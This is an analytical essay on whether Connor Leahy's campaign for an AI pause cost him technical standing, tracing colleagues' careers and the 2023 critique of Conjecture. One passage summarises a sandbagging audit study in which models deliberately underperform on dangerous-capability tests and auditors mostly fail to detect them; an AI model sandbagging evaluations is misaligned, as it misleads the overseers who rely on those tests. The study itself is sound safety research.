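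Both papers cite the Conjecture report. The citation by Cunningham and colleagues is weak evidence, since Sharkey co-wrote both the report and the paper. Anthropic's is better evidence because its researchers had no stake in Conjecture's reputation, although the report had built on one of their suggestions and they may have been glad to mention it. Cunningham and colleagues also studied EleutherAI's Pythia models, and the Anthropic team trained its small model on EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile.

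In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in their commercial models. Leo Gao, who co-founded EleutherAI with Leahy, was first author on OpenAI's paper. By then, researchers tended to trace the method to the two 2023 papers, so Conjecture's part in it was becoming harder to see. This happens to most early reports once fuller papers exist.

Opinion of sparse autoencoders has since become more mixed. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a much simpler technique detected harmful requests better, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anthropic later used related tools to trace how its models arrive at an answer. A researcher who now thinks less of the 2022 report could have purely technical reasons.

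Leahy did not write the report, so the citations show only that his campaign didn't taint technical work done at his company.

Of the four possible outcomes, citations and reuse come closest to ruling out that researchers marked the work down in retrospect. Researchers kept using it, and any decline probably had nothing to do with politics. EleutherAI's data and models clearly had standing before March 2023, so the argument that there was never any standing to lose can only apply to Leahy's own share in them. But citations are no better than use of the models for distinguishing intact standing from reclassification.

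### How EleutherAI describes its founders

EleutherAI has had to decide several times how prominently to name Leahy when it explains where it came from.

| Date | Account | Founders named |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | EleutherAI's first-year history, with Leahy as a co-author | Leahy, introduced as "one man with a history of getting into trouble building large models" |
| October 2022 | The paper by Phang and colleagues on doing research in public | None |
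| March 2023 | EleutherAI's announcement of its nonprofit institute | Leahy and Black, with a long farewell from Leahy |
| Late 2023 | Biderman's statement to the Senate forum | None; the founders are "independent researchers" |
| December 2026 | EleutherAI's "about" page | Leahy, Black and Gao, in that order |

The timing of Leahy's campaign doesn't explain which documents name him. His name is missing in October 2022, five months before the pause letter, and present in December 2026, nine months after he announced that he was joining ControlAI. The type of document is a better explanation. A history of a group names its founders, while a paper on working methods or a request for public money has little need to. The working-methods paper and the funding request don't name Black and Gao as founders either, even though Gao co-wrote the 2022 paper.

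Biderman had a possible motive for distancing herself from Leahy. She was asking senators to pay for more computing power for open research, and arguing that keeping models closed merely hides their dangers. In those same months, Leahy was urging governments to stop the development of more powerful systems. But nothing in her statement suggests that she left him out on purpose, and she might have described three little-known founders to a senator as "independent researchers" anyway.

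Leahy and EleutherAI parted on friendly terms in March 2023. Leahy wrote that he was handing control of the group to "my trusted friends", and according to the group's longer history, Biderman eventually came to share his view that unpaid volunteers were not enough. The parting came about three weeks before the pause letter, so it shows only that there was no quarrel before the campaign began.

Since then, he has still been credited with founding the group but hasn't taken part in its new work. Leahy announced the Pile's name to his colleagues in 2020. The Common Pile of 2025 keeps the name, but Leahy isn't among its authors, as one would expect two years after he left.

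A board seat would be a better sign of trust than a mention in a history. EleutherAI had promised Leahy one in March 2023, but Siviq, a website that publishes data from nonprofits' tax filings, lists only Biderman, Colin Raffel and Emad Mostaque as board members for 2024. Mostaque founded Stability AI, which had supported EleutherAI. Either Leahy had left by then or he never took up the seat. The filing gives no reason, though he had his own company to run. Signing the pause letter probably didn't disqualify him, because Mostaque had signed it too.

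## How colleagues who stayed in research fared, and who else turned to campaigning

Sid Black is the closest match for Connor Leahy. The two co-founded EleutherAI and then Conjecture, they share several papers, and Black seems to have had no more conventional credentials than Leahy. Black then became a researcher for the British government, while Leahy went to ControlAI. If campaigning reduces a person's technical standing, Leahy should have lost more of it than Black.

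### The colleagues who stayed

Black works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. His staff page, AISI's *Sid Black*, lists him as a research engineer. MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, calls him a research scientist in its biography, *Sid Black*, and says he builds tests of what AI agents can do unsupervised. The biography describes his work at EleutherAI and Conjecture as training and testing language models, studying their internals and working on programming agents.

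Sid Black has kept publishing research. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI lists "Auditing Games for Sandbagging", from December 2025, on its page *Sid Black*. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, such as when a model fails a test of dangerous abilities that it could pass. In the auditing game, a red team prepares models, and a blue team tries to work out which are sandbagging and which are simply weak. Neither studying the models' answers nor using simple methods to look inside the models reliably separated the two kinds. Extra training brought back the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the weak models too, so a blue team relying on it could mistake a weak model for a sandbagging one.

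Black also still shares his research publicly. His profile on the forum LessWrong, *Sid Black*, includes a study with Satvik Golechha and Joseph Bloom for which the three released code, data and saved copies of their models. Other researchers can therefore judge him on more recent work than GPT-NeoX-20B.

Lee Sharkey left Conjecture, co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, and is now a principal investigator at the interpretability company Goodfire, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. In the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan (2025) introduced him as best known for his early work on sparse autoencoders. That work includes the 2022 report he wrote at Conjecture, so his time there is a large part of why other researchers know him.

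The interview was about something newer. A sparse autoencoder splits up a network's activity, whereas attribution-based parameter decomposition splits up the parameters themselves:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Here θ stands for all the network's parameters, and each P is a component with a value for every parameter, though many of the values may be zero. The components must add up to the original network (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed for any one input (minimality), and each should be as simple as possible (simplicity). In a network that can both translate French and add numbers, for example, one component might do the translating, and removing it should not affect the addition. "Attribution" refers to how the method estimates each component's importance for a given input.

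Sharkey's method continues a line of work from Conjecture. Beren Millidge and Black's 2022 study also broke weights into parts, but only one matrix at a time. Sharkey's method allows parts to extend across the whole network and selects them by what the network uses. His team has since developed a successor, stochastic parameter decomposition. Anyone who has lost confidence in sparse autoencoders can therefore judge him on his work on parameter decomposition instead.

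Millidge has always been an insider in AI. His CV lists a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience from Edinburgh, completed in 2021. In May 2023 he was one of Apollo's four co-founders, and by July he had left to co-found Zyphra, where he is chief scientist. According to labindex, a directory of AI companies, he had also been Conjecture's head of research.

Zyphra builds AI models, and its aims are very different from ControlAI's. It describes its mission as giving everyone the freedom to own their intelligence "in the age of superintelligence". Its research includes a training dataset of five trillion tokens, more than most academic groups could produce. A March 2026 paper listed among Zyphra's announcements, which Millidge co-wrote, describes a way to reduce the memory that language models use on long texts. Most models store information about every token they have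 read. The paper's method combines this kind of storage with a recurrent network, which compresses everything into a fixed-size memory. The combined model stores in full only the tokens that the recurrent network failed to predict.

*Beren Millidge*, a three-sentence author biography on NVIDIA's website, names Zyphra, Oxford and Edinburgh but not Conjecture. The omission is weak evidence of embarrassment, because the biography is short and also leaves out Apollo.

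The other two colleagues come from EleutherAI. Leo Gao went to OpenAI, where he worked on sparse autoencoders. Stella Biderman, who was running EleutherAI by 2023, also took part in politics. She asked the Senate forum for clearer copyright law as well as money for open research, and she could point to current work when she did. EleutherAI had just released a set of models for mathematics, and she reported that academics at more than a dozen universities had written to say they were excited about it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had invited her to speak at workshops on AI and mathematical reasoning.

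Her example suggests that a researcher can lobby politicians and remain a researcher. But she was asking for something her colleagues wanted. More computing power for open research would benefit most people in the field outside the big companies, whereas a pause would stop some of them from doing their jobs.

Several of these people co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems. Sharkey is first among its 29 authors, who include Biderman and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Harvard. One of the DeepMind authors is Arthur Conmy, whose CV lists a 2023 internship at Conjecture.

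These careers make it unlikely that working at Conjecture was enough to ruin a researcher's reputation. Sharkey and Black did much of the work that the company's critics complained about, and both found good research jobs afterwards. MATS names Conjecture in both their biographies, but it had little reason to leave the company out, since Conjecture was once the programme's fiscal sponsor in London. However, much of the criticism was about Leahy as chief executive and did not apply to his employees.

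### From Conjecture to the campaign

Gabriel Alfour made nearly the same move as Leahy. Before Conjecture, he ran Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. According to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, GPT-3 made him worry about catastrophe, so he studied AI, joined EleutherAI and met Leahy there. He later became an adviser to ControlAI.

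His position on policy is now hard to tell apart from Leahy's. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose both deregulation and a ban on new American data centres. They argue that such a ban would not address the danger directly and would leave people free to build dangerous systems, so they want to prohibit superintelligence itself.

Alfour is a weak test of whether campaigning damages technical standing, because machine learning researchers had given him little credit to lose. He had real experience as an engineer, but he isn't an author of the Pile, GPT-Neo or GPT-NeoX-20B, and outsiders could never try his main contribution to AI, cognitive emulation.

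Adam Shimi also turned to campaigning, but his case is an even weaker test of whether technical credibility survives the move. ControlAI's *About Us* listed him as a policy researcher in May 2026. At Conjecture he ran Refine, the programme for independent researchers, and wrote about how alignment research should be done. Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)*, a list of posts connected with the company, includes his "Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment". Such work can be valuable, but it is closer to the philosophy of science than to engineering, and it gives other researchers no model or dataset to test.

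The moves were not independent of one another. *Gabriel Alfour*, Alfour's Alignment Forum profile, announces *The Compendium*, a long account of the risks of advanced AI that he wrote with Leahy, Shimi, Chris Scammell and ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti. At least four of the five had worked at Conjecture. They had discussed the same danger with each other for years, so they should not be counted as four separate cases of someone giving up research for politics.

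The profile of Leahy published by his employer, ControlAI, lists subjects he can speak on, including how quickly AI is advancing, what catastrophes it could cause and why society needs strong institutions. None of them is about training a model or finding out how one works inside. MATS introduces Black through his research interests, such as predicting what AI agents will be able to do.

The two biographies are written for different readers, so the contrast between them may not show reclassification. ControlAI's is for people who might put Leahy on television or invite him to brief a government, and MATS's is for people who might want Black to supervise their research. Black's biography would probably look much like Leahy's if he needed to appeal to television producers.

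### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Even if researchers rated Black's technical ability well above Leahy's in 2026, it would be hard to tell how much of the gap was a penalty for campaigning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers would have given Black 7 out of 10 as an engineer and Leahy 5 in early 2023, because Black had led the work on the largest model, and that by 2026 the scores were 8 and 3. The gap would have grown from 2 points to 5. One of the 3 extra points would come from Black's later research, and the other 2 from Leahy's lower score. Those 2 points could reflect a penalty for campaigning, the usual loss of standing for someone who last worked on a well-known open model in 2022, or both.

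Black and Leahy also chose their own paths, so the gap between them may have causes other than campaigning. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper credits Leahy with the discussion of alignment, and he was already the group's public face in 2021. He may have left engineering because he had been losing interest in it for years, or because he was less good at it than Black. In either case, the gap would have widened without a campaign. Conjecture's shortage of money in 2025 may also have pushed him away from engineering.

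The successful colleagues are also the easiest to find. Someone who left Conjecture and failed to get another research job would not have a biography on a research programme's website. And several of those who did well went to AI safety organisations, where many people share at least some of Leahy's fears. Black's job at the institute is good evidence of what safety researchers think of him, but weaker evidence of what the rest of machine learning thinks. Gao's and Millidge's careers are better evidence of that.

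If Leahy ranked below all five colleagues in technical standing, that would happen by chance one time in six. If Alfour were added and the two campaigners ranked at the bottom of the seven, that would be stronger evidence, because the probability of it happening by chance is 1 in 21. But that calculation treats the two men as unconnected, and they ran a company together.

### Campaigners who kept publishing

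Someone who campaigned while continuing to do research would be a more useful case than any of these colleagues, because a lack of new work could not explain a fall in that person's standing. The table applies the four tests and adds a column for research done while campaigning.

| Person | Technical work first | Outsider | Startup alignment lab | Campaigned for a pause or ban | Published research while campaigning |
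|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Gabriel Alfour | Mostly in cryptocurrency | Apparently | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Adam Shimi | Research methods, not models | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Policy work |
| Joseph Miller | Yes | Apparently | No, a nonprofit | Yes | Yes, while campaigning part-time |
| Max Tegmark | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Max Tegmark is a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. He also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which came out nearly two years after the letter. His co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two companies that the letter had asked to stop training larger models. This is good evidence that researchers can campaign without being shunned by their peers. But Tegmark isn't an outsider, so his experience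 is a poor guide to Leahy's.

Some campaigners publish about governance instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but leave today's safe uses of AI alone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their paper appears on the publishing site of a large scholarly society for AI, so a proposal to stop AI development can get into the academic literature. But a machine learning researcher would still judge it as policy, and wouldn't learn from it whether its authors can train a network.

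Joseph Miller comes closest to the case that would distinguish a penalty for campaigning from the ordinary fading of credibility. He runs PauseAI UK, the British branch of a group that organises protests for a global pause. According to FAR.AI's page *Joseph Miller*, he was previously a research engineer there. ML Anthology's *Miller, Joseph*, a list of conference and journal papers, shows him as sixth of eleven authors on a 2023 study of KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The team trained opponents that beat KataGo by luring it into serious blunders, even though they were not better at Go.

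He was first author of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe does a particular job, such as working out that "Mary" should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". To test the claim, they disable the rest of the network and measure how much of the ability is left. A common formula is:

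faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything disabled) ÷ (whole model's score − score with everything disabled)

If the whole model scores 4, the disabled one 0 and the circuit 3, the faithfulness is 0.75, which suggests that the circuit accounts for three quarters of the behaviour. But researchers can disable part of a network in several ways, such as setting its output to zero, to its average, or to its value for a different sentence. Miller and his colleagues found that such small choices often changed the scores considerably, so some published circuits may be less faithful than they looked.

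*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study by other researchers of how models read ambiguous sentences, cites the paper among its sources on measuring faithfulness. It also reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that the circuit alone produced the effect about three and a half times as strongly as the whole model. That is hard to interpret as a share of the model's behaviour, which fits Miller's warning about how much weight to put on these scores.

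Joseph Miller co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which appeared in January 2025. By February 2025 he was promoting PauseAI protests in several countries, in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*. The paper gives his affiliation as MATS, not PauseAI, and some of its 29 authors may hardly have known him. Still, he was organising protests against the work of companies that employed some of his co-authors, and apparently nobody objected strongly enough to keep him off the paper.

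Miller was only a part-time campaigner at that point. In the comments on *One Year of PauseAI UK*, he says the February protest was small because he was busy and put far less work into it than usual. He began to spend most of his time on PauseAI around June 2025, and the evidence ends there. ML Anthology lists one later paper under his name, "ContextBench", which appeared at a leading conference in 2026 and is about rewording a text so that it triggers a chosen feature or behaviour in a model. But *Joseph Miller*, another bibliographic profile, dates the first version to June 2025, so he must have done most of the research before the switch.

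The paper may not be Miller's, because both lists match authors by name, and the second also credits Joseph Miller with a dust-resistant optical connector. But it probably is his, since Joseph Bloom, who worked with him on the open-problems survey, is also listed as an author. The conference hides authors' names from its reviewers, so acceptance would show that the work was good, but not what the reviewers thought of PauseAI.

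*One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) describes a year of political organising: two conferences, an open letter signed by 63 politicians and a march of around 300 people in London. Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig and was the last-named author on the Go paper, spoke at PauseAI's event in the European Parliament that February. A former co-author was therefore happy to appear with Miller's organisation, but Russell had signed the pause letter himself, so he was one of the researchers least likely to think less of anyone for joining the campaign.

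The page *Joseph Miller* on OxTalks, Oxford's events calendar, gives his affiliation as "University of Oxford, PauseAI" and lists a November 2025 talk titled "Why AI Will Cause Human Extinction". The listing is weak evidence that Miller still has a place in academic life, because he organised and hosted the talk himself, in a college bar.

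## How alignment researchers judged Conjecture and its chief executive

The fullest direct assessment of Leahy is *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which appeared in June 2023, less than three months after the pause letter. Two people wrote it and posted it anonymously, under the name Omega, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it funds a lot of AI safety research. One of the two was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other had no technical role but knew the effective altruism community.

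They sent a draft to Conjecture and to a small group of experienced alignment researchers at several organisations, and they printed Conjecture's full reply. It is hard to know how useful this checking was. The authors later mentioned that a handful of reviewers had not disagreed with their low estimate of Conjecture's stature, but a reviewer can leave a point unchallenged without agreeing with it.

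They picked Conjecture because of its funding, not its campaign. Their series covered safety organisations with more than about $10 million a year in funding, and Conjecture had raised roughly that much in 2022. The series began with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that did not campaign for a pause, and was to cover Anthropic after Conjecture.

Nearly everyone in the argument thought that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, so their opinions aren't a reliable guide to those of machine learning researchers in general. Someone who finds talk of extinction far-fetched might well judge Leahy's campaign more harshly than they did, and his models more favorably.

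### The research and the team

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* judged most of Conjecture's public research to be of low quality. The original version, which is still on LessWrong, rated it below the average machine learning conference paper and said that all of it combined would at best pass as a workshop paper. (Workshops are smaller meetings, usually held alongside a conference, that accept early results.) After four days of argument in the comments, the authors revised the copy on the effective altruism forum. They softened their advice against working at Conjecture to a preference for most other safety organisations, but judged the research more harshly, writing that even combined it would not reach workshop standard.

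They complained that the researchers left assumptions unstated, cherry-picked evidence and didn't say how confident they were in each claim. They examined "Simulators", the polytope study and the infohazard policy in detail because Conjecture's leaders had been excited about them in the third quarter of 2022. As a result, they mentioned the sparse autoencoder report, which came out that December, only in passing. This is a serious gap, since Anthropic's researchers cited the report a few months later.

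For comparison, the authors named two pieces of work from Redwood that they considered more original and rigorous. One traced the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The other was causal scrubbing, a way of testing such explanations. If an explanation implies that some activity inside a network doesn't matter, researchers can swap in activity from a different input and check whether the model performs as well as before. Experiments can disprove this kind of claim, but it is hard to say the same of the claims in "Simulators".

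A commenter who had known some of Conjecture's founders in the early days of EleutherAI shared the complaint about the research, saying that only a few posts, including the polytope study, had been as good as expected from the team. The commenter also called Leahy a colleague and a friend, and was unconvinced by the criticism of his character. This is some of the best evidence in the exchange because the commenter had thought highly of the founders, was disappointed by their company and did not mention the campaign. It supports the rival explanation that Leahy lost standing because of the startup lab, not the activism.

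On 16 June, after commenters challenged them, the authors added a section on the leaders' thin track record. They compared the leaders with Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human preferences. In this method, people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The authors knew of no equally significant advance by Leahy or other key staff, and asked readers for examples of impressive work from before Conjecture. Very few people in alignment would compare well with Christiano. Still, the authors were well aware of EleutherAI's models and evidently did not count them.

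### GPT-2, changes of mind and Stability AI

The two critics treated Leahy's 2019 claim to have replicated GPT-2 as evidence of carelessness, and said they had seen no sign of a dramatic change since. But they gave him credit for admitting the mistake in public, called even a partial copy impressive for an undergraduate, and wrote that the project does "attest to Connor's technical abilities". They acknowledged his early engineering even though they distrusted him and he had already signed the pause letter.

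They also accused him of inconsistency about releasing models. He had held back his full-size GPT-2 model in 2019, but by June 2021 he was arguing that open releases helped alignment research, and in July 2022 he published one of the most restrictive secrecy policies at any AI company. Several commenters objected to this criticism, arguing that people who expect to be punished for changing their minds will stop doing so in public. The authors replied that he had gone from one confident extreme to the other without substantial new evidence and with little public explanation.

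There may have been new evidence, though. In its reply, Conjecture described the earlier releases as "pre-Chinchilla", a reference to a March 2022 study in which DeepMind found that developers had been training their models on too little text, and that a smaller model trained on more text could beat a much larger one. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B a month before that study, and Conjecture published its policy four months after it. The finding could reasonably have made someone more worried about small open models, although Conjecture did not spell out the argument.

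The accusation about Stability AI is more complicated. Stability had raised $100 million and was best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The authors argued that Leahy had helped bring it into being and so had sped up the race to build more powerful AI. They reasoned as follows:

1. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI and attracted skilled volunteers to it.
2. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, was active on EleutherAI's Discord server and recruited much of his first team there.
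3. Stability credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and a language model, StableLM, in April 2023.
4. Another well-funded laboratory made competition fiercer, and its habit of releasing models openly would make any future pause harder to enforce.

There is good evidence that Stability benefited from EleutherAI. Mostaque said in February 2023 that the group had "basically split into two", with those working on capabilities at Stability and those working on alignment at Conjecture. The evidence that this sped up the AI race is much weaker. The critics conceded that Stability had done little to advance the underlying algorithms, and that Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic. They also did not show that Mostaque could not have hired a similar team elsewhere. One commenter doubted that extra competitors speed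 up progress at all, since they split the available investment and make a profitable monopoly less likely.

The authors said they would think better of Leahy if he acknowledged his role in Stability's formation. Conjecture's leaders answered that the authors were "pointing the finger in the wrong direction". They said the race was being driven by OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building superintelligence because they wanted to.

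Some safety researchers held EleutherAI's open models against Leahy because they were useful and spread widely, qualities that would normally add to a developer's technical credibility. Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, was among several people who privately warned him, while he was still leading EleutherAI, that an open-source collective would be hard to control. The objection therefore predated the campaign. It was not about the models' quality, and the critics granted that the models had made valuable safety research possible.

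### What Leahy told investors and officials

The authors ranked misrepresentation first among their worries about Leahy's character, but it is also the hardest for readers to check. An experienced safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. The authors said that several other sources supported this but had all asked for confidentiality. The authors admitted that this made it difficult for Conjecture to defend itself.

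Conjecture made both aims public in April 2022, when it said in its launch announcement that a for-profit company with products was the best way to expand alignment research. An investor who read the announcement would have known about the safety work, so the dispute is over how much Leahy stressed each aim to each audience. Marius, a commenter who had talked to current and former staff, had the impression that Leahy was very direct with investors about reducing the risk of extinction. Another commenter believed the critical post and had considered writing one too. An outsider can't settle the dispute, because one side relies on anonymous sources and the other on unnamed staff.

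The authors had also heard that Conjecture presented its people to governments as experts with stature in AI safety, "when in reality they are not". A commenter, TurnTrout, asked what made someone an expert. Omega replied that Conjecture's research was weak and that many senior researchers did not regard the company as a top alignment organisation.

Erik, who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic alignment group at Berkeley, thought this was the wrong test. In his view, an expert who advises a government needs to have thought deeply about the problem, know the range of opinion among safety researchers and understand AI in general. Judging mostly by Leahy's talks and podcast appearances, Erik thought Leahy did "decently well" on these criteria. He could name more expert people, but the number was "closer to 10 than 100".

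Erik credited Leahy with a good understanding of AI risk and of the field, which is different from being able to train a model or run a research team. He had formed this opinion from Leahy's public speaking, so the outreach seems to have helped Leahy's reputation with at least one academic researcher.

### The charge of alarmism

The authors wrote that they were generally excited to see more public awareness of the danger, but they feared that Leahy's outreach was alarmist and could make people take the risk of extinction less seriously. A footnote cited interviews in which he had called advanced AI "god-like".

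Some commenters asked whether alarm was simply the right response to an alarming situation. One reply cited the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects all of them. Suppose ten organisations each consider making a dramatic public warning, and nine conclude that it would backfire. The tenth, which may just have overestimated the benefits the most, goes ahead, and the result affects everyone. The argument assumes that the members share a goal and have similar information. It is a reason to consult the others first, but it doesn't show that Leahy was wrong.

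Another commenter compared Leahy to Linus Pauling, the chemist who picketed the White House and sued the American government over nuclear tests. The commenter argued that Pauling's extreme demands made moderate arms control look reasonable, and that Leahy might do the same for AI regulation. Less flatteringly, a listener counted the word "stupid" 42 times in a 65-minute interview with Leahy.

The authors also reported that Conjecture was losing goodwill with policymakers, but again could not name their sources. One sceptical reader asked who the sources were and pointed out that politicians had started talking about AI risk much as Conjecture wanted.

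### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's leaders called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. They agreed that their research had been weak, as they had already written in 2022. But they objected that, in their view, strategic disagreements were "bleeding into reputational accusations". They had criticised effective altruists for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. They also thought that OpenAI should not have released GPT-4, and that ARC's testing had helped make it look safer than it was. They wrote that anyone who cared about slowing the race should push for a ban on superintelligence.

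The authors replied that they shared some of these concerns, did not find them especially controversial and had not held them against Conjecture. They softened the tone, added examples and made it clearer that Leahy had admitted his GPT-2 mistake, but they would not withdraw their main criticisms.

They may well have been sincere about this, but their way of judging organisations reflected a strategic disagreement. They gave most weight to research output, and they recommended working on the alignment teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind over working at Conjecture. A commenter objected that Conjecture deserved credit for trying to stop the development of dangerous AI, while the recommended companies were racing to build it. Under the researchers' standard, Leahy could hardly improve his rating by briefing a minister instead of working on a paper. A campaigner's rating would fall under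 that standard even if the assessor had no objection to the campaign.

Conjecture also said that most of the post's material came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and about 15 people who helped distribute its money. The authors denied this and said that more than 90 percent of the post rested on public information and their own views. But they had formed those views partly in conversations with Conjecture and others in the field, so readers can't tell from the figure how much of the post they could verify.

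### Whether output is a fair test of exploratory research

Marius made the most detailed case against the critique, although he also had doubts about the company's leadership and about cognitive emulation. As he understood it, Conjecture had been unhappy with how long the polytope project took, so it had switched to research sprints of about two weeks, publishing preliminary results and moving on if they weren't promising. He called this a hits-based approach, in which most projects fail and a rare success makes up for the rest. He argued that such a team should be judged by its process, and that conference standards didn't apply because the posts were never meant as conference papers.

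A commenter called Rohin objected that funders need some way to decide what to fund, and that an organisation can't claim their money just by saying it is looking for hits. Rohin argued that if there were good reasons to expect a future hit from Conjecture, its defenders should give them.

Simple arithmetic shows why both had a point. If each project has a probability p of producing a hit, then:

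chance of no hits in n projects = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a good team has a 5 percent chance of success on each project and a poor team has a 1 percent chance. After twelve projects, the good team would have no successes 54 percent of the time, and the poor team 89 percent of the time. A record with no successes therefore raises the odds that a team is poor, but only by a factor of about 1.6. Rohin was right that output is evidence, but a year of output is weak evidence, as Marius argued.

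Marius then named some results. He thought the work on weight matrices and sparse autoencoders had been valuable because several independent researchers he knew had changed direction to follow it up. He conceded that it was less influential than Anthropic's study of superposition or Redwood's causal scrubbing, but said that about three people had done it in two weeks. The authors said this improved their opinion, but that the cost of the failures had to count too, and that $10 million and twenty staff was a lot to spend on speculation. Marius thought only about eight people had worked on the published research.

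Although they disagreed on other points, Rohin persuaded Marius that publicly advising people against an employer should not require stronger evidence than recommending one.

Opinion of "Simulators" was just as divided. The authors found the essay helpful for newcomers but thought most researchers already had similar ideas. One commenter called it the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. A hostile reply, apparently from janus, who wrote "Simulators", said the authors had wrongly attributed to it a claim about superintelligent characters.

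### Which charges depend on the campaign

Most of the criticisms do not depend on Leahy's campaigning. The table separates his dealings with investors from those with officials, because only the latter were part of the campaign.

| Charge | Evidence | Without the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality research | Published posts, with some private conversations | Stands, and Conjecture partly agreed |
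| Thin track record | Public careers and papers | Stands |
| Overstated GPT-2 result | Leahy's own correction | Stands; dates from 2019 |
| Changing positions on releases | Public statements and releases | Stands |
| Part in the race through Stability AI | Mostly public, with some private warnings | Stands |
| Misleading investors | Confidential sources | Stands or falls with the sources |
| Misleading officials | Confidential sources | Mostly disappears |
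| Alarmist outreach | Public interviews and confidential reports | Disappears |

Dislike of the campaign could still have influenced how hard the authors pressed the other charges. Critics are more tempted to bring up a mistake that a student corrected within a week if he later appears on television than if he becomes a quiet engineer. One reader found the post more personally judgmental than the same authors' critique of Redwood, which had similar funding to Conjecture and also hired mostly people without research experience. The difference might be a reaction to the campaign, or equally to Leahy himself, who was unusually prominent for the head of a small company and whose career included many incidents to write about.

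The timing makes it less likely that the campaign greatly damaged Conjecture's reputation. Conjecture's leaders complained that discussions in August 2022 had shaped what most safety leaders in the San Francisco Bay Area thought of the company. If they were right, much of the damage occurred about seven months before the pause letter. Conjecture also reportedly had little success raising money from major effective altruist funders, although no date was given for this.

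Others also had concerns about Conjecture. When *Omega's Shortform* discussed the angry reception of the critique, a commenter, Oli, disagreed strongly with the critique but said he had been considering a post about his own substantial concerns. He thought the evidence about character was the critique's most important part. Another commenter, who had also considered writing a post, complained about staff turnover. This person said that Leahy had told the interpretability team to work on cognitive emulation, that most of the team had left, and that the company had cancelled an interpretability workshop after some participants had already flown to Britain. A current employee replied that he enjoyed working there, as did all six colleagues he had asked, and a former employee recommended the company. People who stay at a company tend to like it, so the survey of six is weak evidence. But the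 complaint about turnover was about management and, again, not about campaigning.

Readers' own views on AI risk may have affected their judgment of the critique of Conjecture. By one count, it had a net score of 113 from 80 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum but only 13 from 66 votes on LessWrong. One explanation was that LessWrong readers were closer to Conjecture in culture and in their pessimism. However, the Redwood critique had a larger gap, 338 to 1, though it reached LessWrong weeks late and drew only 12 votes there. The two forums may instead have different attitudes to criticism.

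In mid-2023, Leahy's critics among safety researchers described him as a vocal public advocate for safety, but they still judged him as the head of a research laboratory and thought he was falling short as a fellow researcher. They asked for peer-reviewed papers, clearer evidence and more experienced mentors, which nobody would ask of a protest organiser.

### Assessments since 2023

Two widely read surveys of alignment research, from November 2023 and December 2024, still linked to the critique, although a link doesn't imply agreement.

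The charge of low-quality research looks less convincing now than it did in June 2023. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) papers published that autumn made Conjecture's interim report look like the kind of hit Marius had been hoping for. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (Beren, 2026), Millidge lists joining Conjecture among his achievements of the decade and says that he "helped start the SAE boom". He co-wrote the report and so has an interest in rating it highly, but other researchers' citations support his claim.

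No outside assessment as thorough as the 2023 critique seems to have followed, even after Conjecture closed in March 2026. Alignment researchers may have stopped thinking of Leahy as a researcher whose work they needed to judge. But Conjecture had also published very little technical research for nearly three years, so there was not much left to review.

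## How machine learning researchers, the press and parliaments received the campaigners

Machine learning researchers have argued with Leahy in public but have said very little about him. Since the pause letter, seven people with technical careers have either shared a stage with him or spoken publicly about AI risk or EleutherAI while working close to his old circle. None of the seven is known to have publicly praised or belittled the models he worked on, or to have dismissed him as an activist. Journalists and politicians have said more about him, but few of them could judge his engineering.

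### Debates, a panel and a good deal of silence

In 2023 Leahy debated George Hotz, who became famous for breaking the security of the iPhone and the PlayStation 3 and now builds machine learning software. Like Leahy, Hotz earned his reputation with work that other people could test. He opened by predicting that AI's abilities would keep growing exponentially, which Leahy also believes, so they disagreed mainly about what would follow. A viewer who posted a summary online introduced Leahy as an entrepreneur and AI researcher, best known for EleutherAI, so at least part of the audience still knew him by his technical record.

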